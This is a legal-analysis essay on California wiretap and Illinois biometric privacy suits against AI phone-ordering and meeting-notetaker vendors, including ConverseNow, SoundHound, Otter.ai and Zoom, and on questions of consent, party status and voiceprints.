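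Most of the rulings ConverseNow cited on this point were about website chat. A chat vendor might copy messages as customers send them or retrieve them later from storage, and a customer cannot easily tell which. But voice software has to take in a caller's words as she speaks in order to answer her.

ConverseNow also argued that it could not intercept a conversation to which it was a party. It said that Domino's routes calls to ConverseNow's servers and that callers never reach Domino's. Judge Illston responded that customers phone Domino's and think they are talking to Domino's, when ConverseNow has redirected the call.

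The argument deserved a longer answer. In *Rogers*, the judges excused participants because each person in a conversation knows that the other is listening. Taylor knew that whoever had answered was listening, and was mistaken only about who it was. In *Ribas*, the former husband did not know that Joan Clark was on the line. If ConverseNow was the only listener on Taylor's call, it is hard to identify a second auditor. If Domino's had hired an answering service whose human operators picked up and said "Domino's", few people would call those operators wiretappers for hearing what customers told them.

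However, Taylor was addressing Domino's when she dialled its number, heard its name and ordered its pizza, so it makes sense to treat Domino's as the other party and ConverseNow as the means by which Domino's took part. ConverseNow's first defence supports this reading, since an extension of Domino's is not a separate participant. Defendants may argue in the alternative, but these two arguments weaken each other, because the more completely the assistant speaks for Domino's, the harder it is to say that Taylor was having a conversation with ConverseNow, and a more independent ConverseNow is less like a tape recorder.

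Taylor's theory also has a gap. No Domino's employee joined the call, so if Domino's took part, it did so through ConverseNow, and what an agent hears on a company's behalf normally counts as heard by the company. Taylor could argue that ConverseNow acted for Domino's when it took her order and for itself when it kept her words to improve its product. That distinction fits the capability test reasonably well, but section 631 doesn't contain it, and it makes a company's status during a call depend on what the company can do with the words afterwards.

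In her first *Ambriz* ruling, Judge Lin counted the caller's mistaken belief in Google's favor, as a sign that it was Verizon's agent. Judge Illston used much the same belief to treat ConverseNow as an outsider. The rulings do not conflict directly, because Judge Lin was applying the exemption for phone companies, but a future defendant could reasonably ask why the same mistake should support opposite conclusions about a vendor's role.

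Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) attributes the interception ruling to Taylor not realising that her call had connected her to anyone other than Domino's. Her awareness is relevant to whether she consented, but not to when ConverseNow acquired her words. The live conversation is better evidence of the timing.

Even if another judge accepted the party defence, the vendor would still have to defend a claim under section 632, which applies to participants too and fits a voice agent more naturally. The caller would then allege that the company on the other end of the line recorded them without asking.

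ConverseNow's last argument under section 631 was that Taylor had not properly alleged intent. Taylor replied that she did not need to. Judge Illston thought Taylor had confused two separate questions. A plaintiff can show that a vendor is a third party without showing that it meant to use the conversation, but must still show that it meant to intercept the call. Taylor had met this requirement by alleging that ConverseNow contracts with restaurants to handle their calls and "custom-tailored" its technology to Domino's phone system. This defence is unlikely to help any vendor whose business is answering phones, because its product is designed to take calls. It could matter more to a vendor whose software recorded calls because of a fault.

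### Whether a pizza order is confidential

ConverseNow responded to the section 632 claim by arguing that callers cannot reasonably expect a pizza order to go unrecorded. It wrote that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", a remark Judge Illston called flippant.

ConverseNow relied on *Swarts v. Home Depot* (2023), in which a judge found that a customer had no expectation of confidentiality in an online chat with the retailer's representatives. The *Swarts* judge had distinguished a case about medical communications on a healthcare website. Judge Illston looked up the complaint in *Swarts* and found that the customer had asked about past purchases, possible exchanges and pending orders. He had not alleged that he shared any financial information.

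Taylor's argument rested on her name, address and card details, and Judge Illston found two other cases closer to hers. In *Bales v. Sierra Trading Post* (2013), a customer gave his card details over the phone to representatives who had not told him they were recording. In *Smith v. YETI Coolers* (2024), a payment processor allegedly took shoppers' personal and financial information and used it in a fraud prevention tool. Both judges let the section 632 claims proceed, and the *YETI* judge added that confidentiality is a "fact-intensive inquiry" that is often too difficult to resolve so early. Judge Illston agreed and held that sharing identifying and financial information is enough to allege a confidential communication, "at least at the pleading stage".

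This way of sorting calls fits poorly with *Flanagan*, in which the California Supreme Court made confidentiality depend on the expectation of not being recorded, rather than on how secret the contents were. Under that rule, the toppings and the card number have the same status because they were part of one call, which Taylor either expected to be recorded or did not. The card details can still be evidence of what Taylor expected, since people may be less willing to read out a card number if they think someone is recording. But a customer who planned to pay cash at the door could also have expected not to be recorded.

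The difference between chat and speech explains *Swarts* at least as well. Typing a message creates a written record, while a phone call leaves no record unless somebody makes one. In *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021), the California Supreme Court noted that a person who sends a fax or text message may be taken to have agreed that the recipient will have a record of it.

ConverseNow could have used Taylor's own statement that an automated voice answered. Software that takes an order has to capture some of what the caller says, so a reasonable caller might expect it to store the order. It is less clear that she should also expect it to keep a recording of her voice, and a judge would want to know how the assistant sounded and what it said about itself. If it claimed to be a store employee, as Taylor alleges, ConverseNow would have trouble arguing that callers should have known they were talking to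 a recording device.

The choice between these approaches also affects the size of a class. If card details make a call confidential, ConverseNow could argue that each caller's claim depends on what she disclosed, and that people who paid in person have no claim. If confidentiality depends on what callers reasonably expected when the assistant answered, everyone who heard the same greeting is in a similar position.

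### The settlement and two related suits

ConverseNow has agreed to settle Taylor's suit, according to a court stipulation described in MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026). MLex reported the agreement in June 2026, ten months after Judge Illston's order, and gave no terms. If the settlement covers everyone Taylor hoped to represent, and not only her, it would need the judge's approval. Other judges can still treat the order as persuasive, but it does not establish what ConverseNow did with anyone's call.

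Taylor sued only the vendor. National Law Review's *PIZZA PRIVACY PROBLEM* describes another case, in which a plaintiff sued both Domino's and ConverseNow in a Michigan federal court on behalf of California residents. Including the restaurant company could allow a claim under the fourth clause of section 631, which covers aiding or employing someone else to wiretap. Domino's would be a party to its own calls, so it could not be liable for eavesdropping on them directly, but it might be liable for letting ConverseNow do so if ConverseNow is an outsider.

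Customers in Illinois had already sued both companies on a different theory. Bloomberg Law's *Domino's AI Phone-Order System Collected Voice Prints, Suit Says* (2024) reported that three of them accused Domino's of violating the state's biometric privacy law by using ConverseNow's technology to collect thousands of people's voiceprints without consent since 2020. A CIPA plaintiff does not need to prove that the software made voiceprints.

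### Thompson's call to Chipotle

Thompson filed her suit in late July 2026 in Alameda County Superior Court, a California state court. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) describes a complaint about SoundHound's "Smart Ordering" phone AI, which several restaurant chains use. The complaint alleges that customers' calls to a restaurant's published number go to SoundHound's servers before any human greeting plays. SoundHound lists Chipotle among its restaurant customers and says its technology serves well over 10,000 locations.

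Thompson's account of her call to Chipotle is similar to Taylor's, and she too says the voice agent took her name and credit card details. Bleicher and Landis report that she brings three CIPA claims, a claim for intrusion upon seclusion (a common-law privacy tort), and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

The main difference between the two cases is that Thompson heard a notice that the call "will be recorded". Taylor's complaint described a greeting that did not mention recording, so Judge Illston did not have to decide what a caller agrees to by staying on the line.

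### What a recording notice covers

Thompson argues that the notice did not tell her that an AI company was receiving the call and using it for its own purposes. She says she had no reason to know that SoundHound was involved and so could not have agreed to it.

*LoanMe* offers her some support. The justices reasoned that people who accept that the other party will hear them have not necessarily agreed to let that party record them. They also said that under section 632, consent to using a device for another purpose does not excuse using it to eavesdrop or record. In both passages, consent covers only a particular act, so someone who agrees to be recorded may not have agreed to let another company follow the conversation live.

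SoundHound could fairly respond that Thompson knew someone was recording, kept talking and read out her card number. Recording notices rarely say who made the equipment or where the audio is stored, and few people assume that a restaurant chain built its own phone system. If a notice had to name every company that handles the audio, it would have to name the company that rents out the servers. Thompson would presumably reply that a company storing a file is not learning from it, so the dispute would again depend on the capability test.

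The better position depends on the claim. The notice helps SoundHound least under section 631, because it mentioned a recording but not that anyone was analysing the call as it happened.

The recording notice is much more useful to SoundHound under section 632. The statutory definition of a confidential communication excludes any conversation in which the parties may reasonably expect that it "may be overheard or recorded", and Thompson had just heard that hers would be recorded. She could argue that she expected Chipotle's recording to stay with Chipotle, citing another part of the definition, which covers conversations that a party wants "confined to the parties thereto". But the exclusion applies to recording in general, whoever does it. Unless a judge reads it more narrowly than its words suggest, Thompson will have difficulty with this claim.

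The notice also doesn't mention training AI models. But if Thompson's consent covered SoundHound's listening, the third clause of section 631 would not make the later training unlawful. The training allegation helps her mainly as evidence that SoundHound was acting for itself.

Lawyers' standard advice on notices predates these products. After *LoanMe*, Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications* advised companies to keep telling customers at the start of every call that the company is recording. A restaurant that follows this advice may still lack customers' consent for a vendor to process the call live. Saladrigas and colleagues now recommend that businesses get express consent from all participants before AI processing begins.

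That is awkward for a voice agent, because the vendor already has the call when its software plays a notice. A restaurant could play the notice from its own phone system before connecting the vendor, or the vendor could start transcribing only after the notice ends. Thompson's allegation that calls reach SoundHound before any greeting may matter under the first clause of section 631, which forbids an "unauthorized connection" with a telephone line. It matters less under the second clause, since a caller usually says very little before someone answers.

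Other vendors describe fuller notices. Kea's *Supplementary Voice Data Privacy Notice* says that callers to its restaurant clients will learn that the business uses automated voice ordering and that, if they proceed, certain information about them will be collected, stored and used. A caller who hears this can hang up. Thompson could still object to such a notice if it did not mention an outside company, but it would be harder for her to say that the processing surprised her.

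### What section 632.7 adds

Thompson's complaint, unlike Taylor's, includes a claim under section 632.7, which does not require a mobile or cordless call to be confidential. Saladrigas and colleagues call this a significantly lower threshold than the one in the call-centre cases. For this claim, Thompson does not have to show that a burrito order is private, and the notice cannot defeat it merely by changing what she expected.

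Being a party to the call is also no defence under the section. In *LoanMe*, the lender LoanMe phoned a number that a borrower had given. Her husband, Jeremiah Smith, answered on what he said was a cordless phone and told the caller she was not at home. LoanMe recorded the 18-second call. A beep sounded three seconds in, but the employee did not mention recording. Smith sued on behalf of other people whose calls LoanMe had recorded.

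The appeal court decided that section 632.7 applied only to people who were not part of the call. The section covers anyone who, without the consent of all parties, "intercepts or receives and intentionally records" a call. The court read the section to require that consent be missing for the receiving as well as the recording. People on a phone call always consent to the other person receiving what they say, so on that reading a participant could never violate the section.

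The California Supreme Court read the sentence differently. It held that the consent requirement applies to the recording, and that "intercepts or receives" only describes how a person gets access to the call. The justices compared it to a rule punishing anyone who, without a court's permission, receives a jury summons and fails to report, where the permission clearly applies to failing to report, not to receiving the summons. They also noted that when the legislature added section 632.7 in 1992, it extended an existing exception to the calls that section covers. The exception, which the judges in *Warden* had relied on, allows participants to record evidence of certain crimes.

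This means the hardest question in *Taylor* does not arise for a voice agent. SoundHound needed consent to record whether it was an outsider that intercepted the call or the company Thompson was talking to, which received it.

Whether SoundHound had consent is still undecided, and the notice is an obstacle for Thompson. Section 632.7 requires consent to recording, and she stayed on the line after hearing that the call would be recorded. *LoanMe* did not settle how much notice is enough. The trial judge listened to the call and ruled that the beep gave Smith adequate notice, but the appeal court did not reach the issue. LoanMe also argued that Smith had consented by staying on the line, but the Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding that, as the decision quoted by Severson & Werson shows. A spoken sentence is clearer than a beep, so Thompson has to argue that she agreed to a recording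 by Chipotle and that SoundHound's was a different one. That may be difficult to argue if there was only one recording, made on SoundHound's servers for Chipotle's use.

SoundHound might raise two narrower objections. Section 632.7 applies only if someone *records* the call, so a vendor could argue that a live transcript is not a recording if it discards the audio. That argument is harder to make here because Thompson heard a notice that the call would be recorded. The section also covers only calls between listed pairs of telephones, such as a cellular phone and a landline. It defines cellular and cordless phones but not landlines, and a vendor could claim that a cloud server answering a restaurant's number is none of these. That objection seems unlikely to succeed, given how broadly the justices described the legislature's aim of protecting mobile calls.

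### The vendor's own privacy policy

Bleicher and Landis report that Thompson's complaint quotes SoundHound's privacy policy, which says the company uses conversational data to improve its services and shares some information with data partners. Thompson cites these statements to argue that SoundHound is a third party, not merely the restaurant's tool.

Both sides could quote from the policy, last updated in April 2025, that covers the voice services SoundHound provides through other companies. In support of the view that SoundHound works for the restaurant, it says that for most of these services SoundHound is a "service provider or processor" and handles users' information according to the instructions of the company or merchant offering the service, which could be a restaurant. It refers users to that company's privacy policy for more information. It also says that SoundHound does not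 sell users' personal information, and that it keeps information only as long as the merchant's purposes require before deleting or anonymising it.

But the same policy says that SoundHound may use the information to improve its voice services and to "refine and improve" its own audio recognition. It may also share voice recordings with contractors who check quality, though SoundHound says that it alters the audio first and that the contractors have a duty of confidentiality. Under the capability test, the passages about improvement are probably enough for a claim to survive the pleading stage, just as Google's conditional right to use call data was enough in *Ambriz*. SoundHound would have more room to argue under the extension test, because it could say that better speech recognition is part of the service that restaurants pay for.

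The policy is much less useful to SoundHound as proof of consent. A person who phones for a burrito does not see a web page first, and could look up SoundHound's policy only if she knew that SoundHound was on the line. The policy can therefore count as an admission by the company even if it gave the caller no notice. This gives vendors a reason to say less about how they use data, but SoundHound's policy itself acknowledges that residents of some states have a right to know why a company collects their information. To avoid the problem, a vendor would have to change what it does with calls or make sure that callers hear about it.

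### Why the suit is in a state court

Thompson could probably have added a federal Wiretap Act claim, as plaintiffs with similar allegations often do. Bleicher and Landis think she left it out to improve her chances of staying in state court, where standing rules can be less strict. A federal claim would have given SoundHound a simple way to move the case to federal court.

Under the Class Action Fairness Act, a defendant can move a class action from state to federal court even if it involves only state-law claims. The class must have at least 100 members, the claims must exceed $5 million in total, and at least one class member must be a citizen of a different state from a defendant. At $5,000 per violation, just over 1,000 recorded calls would bring the claims above $5 million.

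Citizenship would be the harder condition for SoundHound to meet. SoundHound AI's *Form 8-K* (2026) lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and an address in Santa Clara, California. A company is a citizen of both the state where it is incorporated and the state of its main place of business. If SoundHound runs its business from Santa Clara and the class is limited to California citizens, SoundHound can't rely on a difference in citizenship. A class of everyone who called from California would be easier to move to federal court because it would include visitors from other states. However, the act has an exception for cases in which at least two-thirds of the class and the main defendants are citizens of the state where the plaintiff sued.

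The choice of court could affect other cases. The federal rulings on the extension and capability tests do not bind state judges. If Thompson's suit stays in Alameda County and either side appeals, a California appellate court could decide whether a company that answers a restaurant's phone is a party to the call, a tool or an eavesdropper. Trial courts across the state would have to follow that decision if it were published.

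## A notetaker that joins the meeting: the Otter.ai litigation

Any participant in a video meeting can bring a notetaker that records everyone else. Justin Brewer says he was recorded this way in February 2025, when another person in a Zoom meeting used software from Otter.ai, where he had no account. He sued Otter that August in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and his proposed class action became the lead case in *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. A year later, Judge Eumi Lee let the main wiretapping and voiceprint claims go forward. She found it plausible that Otter was an outside listener, because the plaintiffs alleged that it kept their conversations and used them for its own business.

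### What the notetaker allegedly does

Brewer's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), filed on August 15, describes a product with more than 25 million users worldwide. Otter's notetaker joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams meeting as a participant and sends the audio to Otter in real time. If the meeting's host has no Otter account, the bot asks the host for permission to join and record. If the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting platform, the bot may join without anyone agreeing at that point. It does not ask the other participants in either case, and only the host can turn it off during the meeting.

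Otter can notify participants before a scheduled meeting, but only if the account holder turns this setting on. Brewer's lawyers contrast Otter with a rival, Read.ai, which they say lets anyone in the meeting stop the recording.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that Brewer felt his privacy was "severely invaded" when he realised that Otter was secretly recording a confidential conversation. The complaint alleges more narrowly that he had no reason to suspect that Otter, "as opposed to the Otter accountholder", would obtain and keep what he said. It does not say whether he saw the bot in the attendee list, or what the meeting was about. Because of the first omission, Otter could argue that he knew about the recording. Several plaintiffs later lost their privacy claims because of omissions like the second.

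Other people sued within weeks. Jasper and Michael Walker sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law (Bloomberg Law, *Otter.ai Handed BIPA Class Suit Over Voice Print Collection*, 2025). The court combined four complaints on October 22, 2025, and the plaintiffs filed a joint complaint in December (Levine, *Otter.ai Privacy Class Action*, 2026).

The joint complaint alleges more than Brewer's. According to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), it alleges that the notetaker also takes screenshots and creates voiceprints, which Otter uses to recognise speakers across meetings. Otter then allegedly trains its speech recognition and other AI models on the recordings and transcripts.

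Otter's own privacy policy supports much of the training allegation. The version Brewer quotes says Otter trains its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts that may contain personal information. It also says Otter gets explicit permission before anyone manually reviews a particular recording, for example when a user rates a transcript and ticks a box. But the user who ticks the box cannot easily consent for everyone else in the recording.

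Brewer's lawyers doubt that the de-identification works, because Otter does not describe its method. They cite a 2024 study in which researchers could often tell whether a particular de-identified clinical note had been used to train a model. The study tested written medical notes, so it offers limited support for a claim about meeting audio. Removing names afterwards would not undo an unlawful interception, but it matters more to how much harm the training could do.

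### What Judge Lee let through

Otter asked the court to dismiss every claim. In its final brief, quoted in MLex's *Otter.ai files reply in support of dismissing US privacy claims* (2026), the company argued that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that they disclosed private information "(or any information whatsoever)", that Otter intercepted anything in transit, or that it got into their computers without authorisation. Judge Lee heard argument on August 3, 2026, and issued her order ten days later.

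*Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, an article for wealth management firms by O'Connell, a consultant to that industry, gives the most detailed account of the order. The order's main results were as follows.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs allege | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | Otter intercepted meetings for a wrongful purpose | Goes forward |
| CIPA's wiretapping provision | Otter listened in without everyone's consent | Goes forward for every California plaintiff |
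| Illinois biometric privacy law | Otter made voiceprints without written consent | Goes forward |
| Invasion of privacy | Otter intruded on private conversations | Goes forward only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider |
| Federal and California computer-access laws | Otter accessed participants' computers without permission | Dismissed |

Most of the dismissals came with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiffs add facts and try again.

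Otter had also argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they had suffered no concrete injury. Judge Lee said at the hearing that she was "not persuaded" (Miller, 2026, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*). In her order, she found that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent was plausibly an injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

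This treats losing control over who hears a conversation as a harm in itself, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that Otter leaked a transcript or that the recording cost them money. A strict rule requiring plaintiffs to show they had disclosed something sensitive would force them to repeat the intercepted conversation in a public court filing before a judge would hear the case, and they have good reason not to do that. Otter's objection that these plaintiffs had disclosed nothing sensitive still has some merit, because a recording of people discussing the weather seems to hurt nobody.

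### Whether Otter listens for the host or for itself

Otter's main defence under CIPA was that it provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Judge Lee rejected this defence for now because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing machine-learning models.

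As in *Valencia*, the plaintiffs alleged actual use, so the order adds little to the dispute between the extension and capability tests. It does suggest that inviting a notetaker into a meeting does not automatically make its vendor an extension of the host.

Otter could respond, as SoundHound might, that its customers pay partly for better speech recognition. But training on the voice of Brewer, who was not a customer, may improve transcripts for millions of strangers, while the account holder who invited the bot needed only a transcript of one meeting.

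Some law firm and industry accounts overstate the ruling. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) says the court found that Otter acted as a third-party eavesdropper. But Judge Lee was only deciding a motion to dismiss, and Otter can still offer evidence about what it does with recordings.

The claim that Otter intercepted speech in transit looks fairly strong. Brewer's complaint cites Otter's help page as stating that the bot transmits meeting data as people talk, and a live transcript requires software to process the words almost immediately. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that the real-time interception claims are going forward. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Gutierrez*, where the plaintiff had no evidence that anyone read her chat messages in transit, should therefore be less of an obstacle here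 than in website chat cases.

Otter has a better argument about secrecy because its bot is visible. In *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court objected to an "unannounced" listener, and a notetaker that appears in the attendee list is at least partly announced. It is less clear how much this tells participants. A guest may think the bot only takes notes for the host and not know that Otter keeps a copy for training.

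People also forget that a notetaker is there. Clifford Chance describes a discrimination suit by Lindsay Waninger, a scientist whose employer, Marathon Engineering, dismissed her in a remote meeting in February 2025. Fireflies, another AI notetaker, was transcribing. After she left, her colleagues kept talking, and one hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". Fireflies then gave her the transcript. Waninger's case is not about wiretapping, but if the people running a meeting can forget the notetaker, a guest's decision to keep talking is weak evidence that the guest agreed to everything it does.

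### A federal claim despite the host's consent

The federal Wiretap Act claim should have been easier for Otter to defeat, because the Act requires only one party's consent and the account holder had consented. The plaintiffs rely on an exception that removes this protection when an interception is meant to further a crime or a tort. IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class action suits* gives intrusion upon seclusion and conversion (wrongly treating another person's property as one's own) as examples of torts that could qualify. O'Connell reports that Judge Lee found this theory plausible.

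A serious objection to this theory is that if recording someone without asking were itself the tort, the exception would cover a great many one-party recordings and leave little of the one-party consent rule. The Ninth Circuit held in *Sussman v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a case about a reporter's hidden camera, that the person recording has to intend some further wrong. The plaintiffs can point to the allegation that Otter keeps people's words after the meeting and trains on them. Otter can say that it recorded to improve a product and make money, and that neither is a tort.

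Judge Lee's ruling on the privacy torts may help Otter with that argument. The invasion-of-privacy claims survived for only one plaintiff, so Otter could question whether it recorded the others in order to intrude on their privacy. The legal questions differ somewhat, because the federal exception depends on what Otter set out to do, while the tort depends partly on what a particular speaker could reasonably expect. Still, the plaintiffs could prove a tortious purpose more easily if more of them had a valid tort claim.

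According to O'Connell, the federal statute allows damages of $10,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever is greater, which is at least twice the fixed sum under CIPA. The federal statute also supports a much larger class. Brewer proposed a nationwide class going back to August 2023 and a separate California group for people who were in the state or whose meeting had a host there. Someone in a meeting with no connection to California would probably have no wiretapping claim in this suit without the tort exception.

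### Why some meetings were not private enough

Several plaintiffs lost their privacy claims because they described their meetings only as private or sensitive. According to Clifford Chance, Judge Lee held that a plaintiff who alleges a confidential communication must give factual detail about its substance. The plaintiff who mentioned a medical provider had done this, because it is obvious why someone would expect such a call to be private.

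Even on a motion to dismiss, judges don't have to accept a label like "sensitive." Requiring a plaintiff to explain what was sensitive makes good sense for invasion of privacy, which depends on a reasonable expectation of privacy. It fits less well with CIPA's section 632, which Brewer's complaint invoked and which uses the term "confidential communication." Under *Flanagan*, a communication is confidential if a person reasonably expected not to be recorded. A routine budget meeting could meet that test. Who attended, what the host announced and whether the bot was visible would be better evidence of that expectation than the meeting's subject.

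Two weeks before the order, ZwillGen suggested that the privacy torts and unfair competition claims could be harder for Otter to defeat than the technical wiretap claims. The privacy torts proved easier to defeat, at least in this round. The core CIPA claim survived for every California plaintiff, including those who had said almost nothing about their meetings.

Plaintiffs should be able to repair the gap fairly easily by saying that a call concerned a diagnosis, a divorce or a salary, without repeating what anyone said. They will face a larger difficulty if they ask the court to approve a class. Otter's notetaker may have recorded sales pitches, job interviews and therapy sessions, and a claim that depends on what each meeting was about is hard to decide for thousands of people together. CIPA's wiretapping provision is a better basis for a class because it does not require a confidential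 conversation.

### Why the computer-access claims failed

The plaintiffs also sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, both mainly anti-hacking laws. According to ZwillGen, these claims recast the same recording as unauthorised access to participants' computers.

Published accounts give two reasons for the dismissal. O'Connell writes that the plaintiffs had not alleged a loss that the statutes recognise, while Mealey's reports that they had not adequately alleged unauthorised access. The federal act lets private parties sue only in limited circumstances, most commonly when a violation has caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Those losses include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring a damaged system, but a guest who finds out that Otter recorded a meeting usually has nothing to repair.

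The access theory is also a poor fit for the product. In Brewer's account, the bot joins a meeting and sends the audio to Otter. His own computer sends his voice to Zoom, as he intended, and Otter picks it up as another participant in the call. That is much more like overhearing him than breaking into his laptop. Leave to amend may not help the plaintiffs much here, since they would need to identify an actual expense, not just describe the same events in more detail.

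### Asking the host to get everyone's consent

Otter's privacy policy asks account holders to "please make sure" they have the "necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends and other third parties before sharing their personal information. The suit would be much weaker if every account holder explained the notetaker and got everyone's consent, because CIPA requires all parties to consent but does not require the vendor to collect that consent itself.

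There is a reasonable practical case for leaving this to the host. The host usually knows who is coming and why, and can leave the notetaker out of a sensitive discussion. Otter has no relationship with most guests before its bot joins the meeting. Makers of ordinary voice recorders do not contact the people their customers record. Otter implies a similar division of responsibility when it argues that it only provides a service for the account holder.

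The comparison with a voice recorder is weaker if Otter keeps the recording. Brewer's lawyers accuse the company of "outsourcing its legal obligations" to its customers. According to ZwillGen's summary, the joint complaint alleges that the duty to get permission is neither intuitive nor prominent, and that Otter buried it in a policy few participants ever see. Otter and its customer can agree on which of them is supposed to ask for permission, but their agreement can't stand in for a guest's consent if nobody asked.

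Even a conscientious host might not get the right permission. A guest who is asked "Do you mind if Otter takes notes?" and says to go ahead has probably agreed to a transcript, but it is much less clear that the guest has agreed to let Otter keep the conversation and train on it. The host would have to understand those practices to explain them, and ZwillGen notes the plaintiffs' complaint that a user could work out how long Otter keeps conversations only by connecting two separate passages of its policy. In one, Otter says it retains data for as long as its purposes require. In the other, it lists training its AI, which has no obvious end date, as one of those purposes.

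Otter's default settings make the delegation harder to defend. The company already has a feature that notifies people before a meeting, and it could turn this on for everyone instead of relying on each account holder to find it. Someone who read the notice could object or stay away, though the notice would not prove that every recipient agreed. ZwillGen advises companies either to get third parties' consent themselves or to build products that nobody can use without it.

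Google has a stronger version of the delegation argument in *Ambriz* because it says its clients had to give notice and did. Otter's policy only asks account holders to get permission, which is poor evidence that a particular host got it. To rely on consent, Otter would need to show what happened in individual meetings. That could be expensive, but it might also help Otter oppose class certification, since some hosts will have asked for permission and others won't have.

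Delegation can also expose the host to liability. O'Connell warns financial firms that a client could sue them directly over an undisclosed recording. Such a suit is possible under sections 631 and 632, but O'Connell overstates the ruling by saying the court held that consent laws reach Otter's customers. No customer was a defendant, and Brewer's proposed class excludes the hosts who authorised the notetaker.

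### When a speaker label becomes a voiceprint

The Walkers' claims depend on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 law that covers data such as fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Before collecting such data, a company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it, and get the person's written permission. It must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. According to Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), the Walkers say Otter did neither.

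BIPA lets people recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data in the same way owes that person for only one violation. If Otter made voiceprints of 10,000 people in Illinois and each recovered once, the total would be between $10 million and $50 million.

A meeting guest who sues under BIPA avoids several of the difficulties of wiretap law. The guest does not need to show that the conversation was private or that Otter was an outsider to it. Even a short apology for being late might be enough speech for the software to measure the guest's voice. BIPA requires written permission, and staying in the meeting after seeing the bot would not count. But the plaintiffs must prove that a voiceprint exists.

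A transcript that attributes each sentence to a speaker may give them a way to do this. Speaker-labelling software commonly divides the audio into short pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, and groups pieces with similar numbers under labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". If the software deletes the numbers when the meeting ends, its maker can argue that it separated the voices without identifying anybody. But numbers that are kept and used to recognise the same person at next week's meeting work much like a fingerprint on file. The joint complaint alleges that Otter keeps the numbers and uses them to recognise people in later meetings.

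A transcript can name a speaker even if the software never analysed anyone's voice. A meeting platform can often identify which participant's connection the sound came from and take the name from that person's account. This method can't distinguish between people sharing a microphone in a conference room, which is one reason a company might compare voices instead.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's BIPA suit against Meta. The suit concerned voiceprints that Meta allegedly collected from Messenger users, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reported that the two sides still disagreed about whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her. Otter could face the same factual dispute once the plaintiffs can examine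 how its software works.

### The test in the Zoom suit

In September 2026, Ken Sheldon and Shanaya Grant sued Zoom under BIPA over its own notetaker, AI Companion (Richards, 2026, *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent*). They allege that the tool tells speakers apart by comparing numerical profiles of their voices, and they cite a 2025 Zoom patent that describes storing voiceprints alongside user accounts.

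A patent may describe something the company's product does not do, so the plaintiffs ran a test. They recorded a meeting that used AI Companion and included guests without Zoom accounts, and separately recorded short voice samples without names attached. They then gave the meeting audio and the samples to Scribe, a Zoom tool for software developers. Scribe allegedly matched each sample to the same person's speech throughout the meeting by voice alone.

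If the result is right, it is good evidence that Scribe can recognise a speaker without using an account name. It is less direct evidence about AI Companion, which did not perform the matching. The plaintiffs connect the two products by citing what they say is Zoom's own statement that Scribe runs on the same technology as its AI features. Zoom could answer that AI Companion does not use that function, or that it discards the profiles after each meeting. The test also required someone to supply voice samples for comparison, and Zoom may not hold such samples for guests.

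Like Otter, Zoom allegedly left consent to the meeting's host. The guests in the test saw only a pop-up saying that AI Companion was on, which did not mention voiceprints or ask for written permission. Some Otter guests may see even less. Sheldon and Grant add that Zoom's annual reports had warned investors about possible BIPA suits, which could help them argue that any violation was reckless and therefore worth $5,000 per person.

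### Terms that a guest never accepted

An account agreement can defeat a voiceprint claim. In September 2026, another federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Meta of secretly capturing Facebook users' voiceprints through its messaging platforms. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that the plaintiff had agreed when he signed up to let Meta use his personal data. Law360's *Meta 'Voiceprint' Privacy Suit Turns On Use Terms, Judge Says* reported that the judge had called the company's privacy and use terms "controlling" at an earlier hearing.

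That reasoning is hard to apply to Brewer, who has never had an Otter account. Contract terms generally bind only the people who accept them, and the account holder who invited the bot had no obvious authority to accept terms for the other participants. An employee might have accepted an employer's rules about recording work calls, but a customer or patient on the same call has not.

Brewer's lawyers mostly avoid the problem by excluding everyone with an Otter account from their proposed class, even people who were only guests at the meeting in question. The Walkers' original class, as Bloomberg Law described it, covered anyone whose voiceprint Otter had collected in Illinois during the previous five years. Otter could argue that the account holders in that group had accepted its terms, but the plaintiffs would reply that a privacy policy about training is not the specific written permission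 that BIPA requires.

The Zoom suit may test this more directly, because its proposed class includes both account holders and guests. Zoom controls entry to its meetings and could ask guests to accept terms before they join. If it already does, the judge may have to decide whether clicking through those terms to join a meeting counts as agreeing to a voiceprint. Otter has less control because its bot joins meetings on other companies' platforms. A guest who accepts Zoom's or Microsoft's terms has made no agreement with Otter, so Otter would have to ask for consent inside the meeting and wait for an answer before transcribing.

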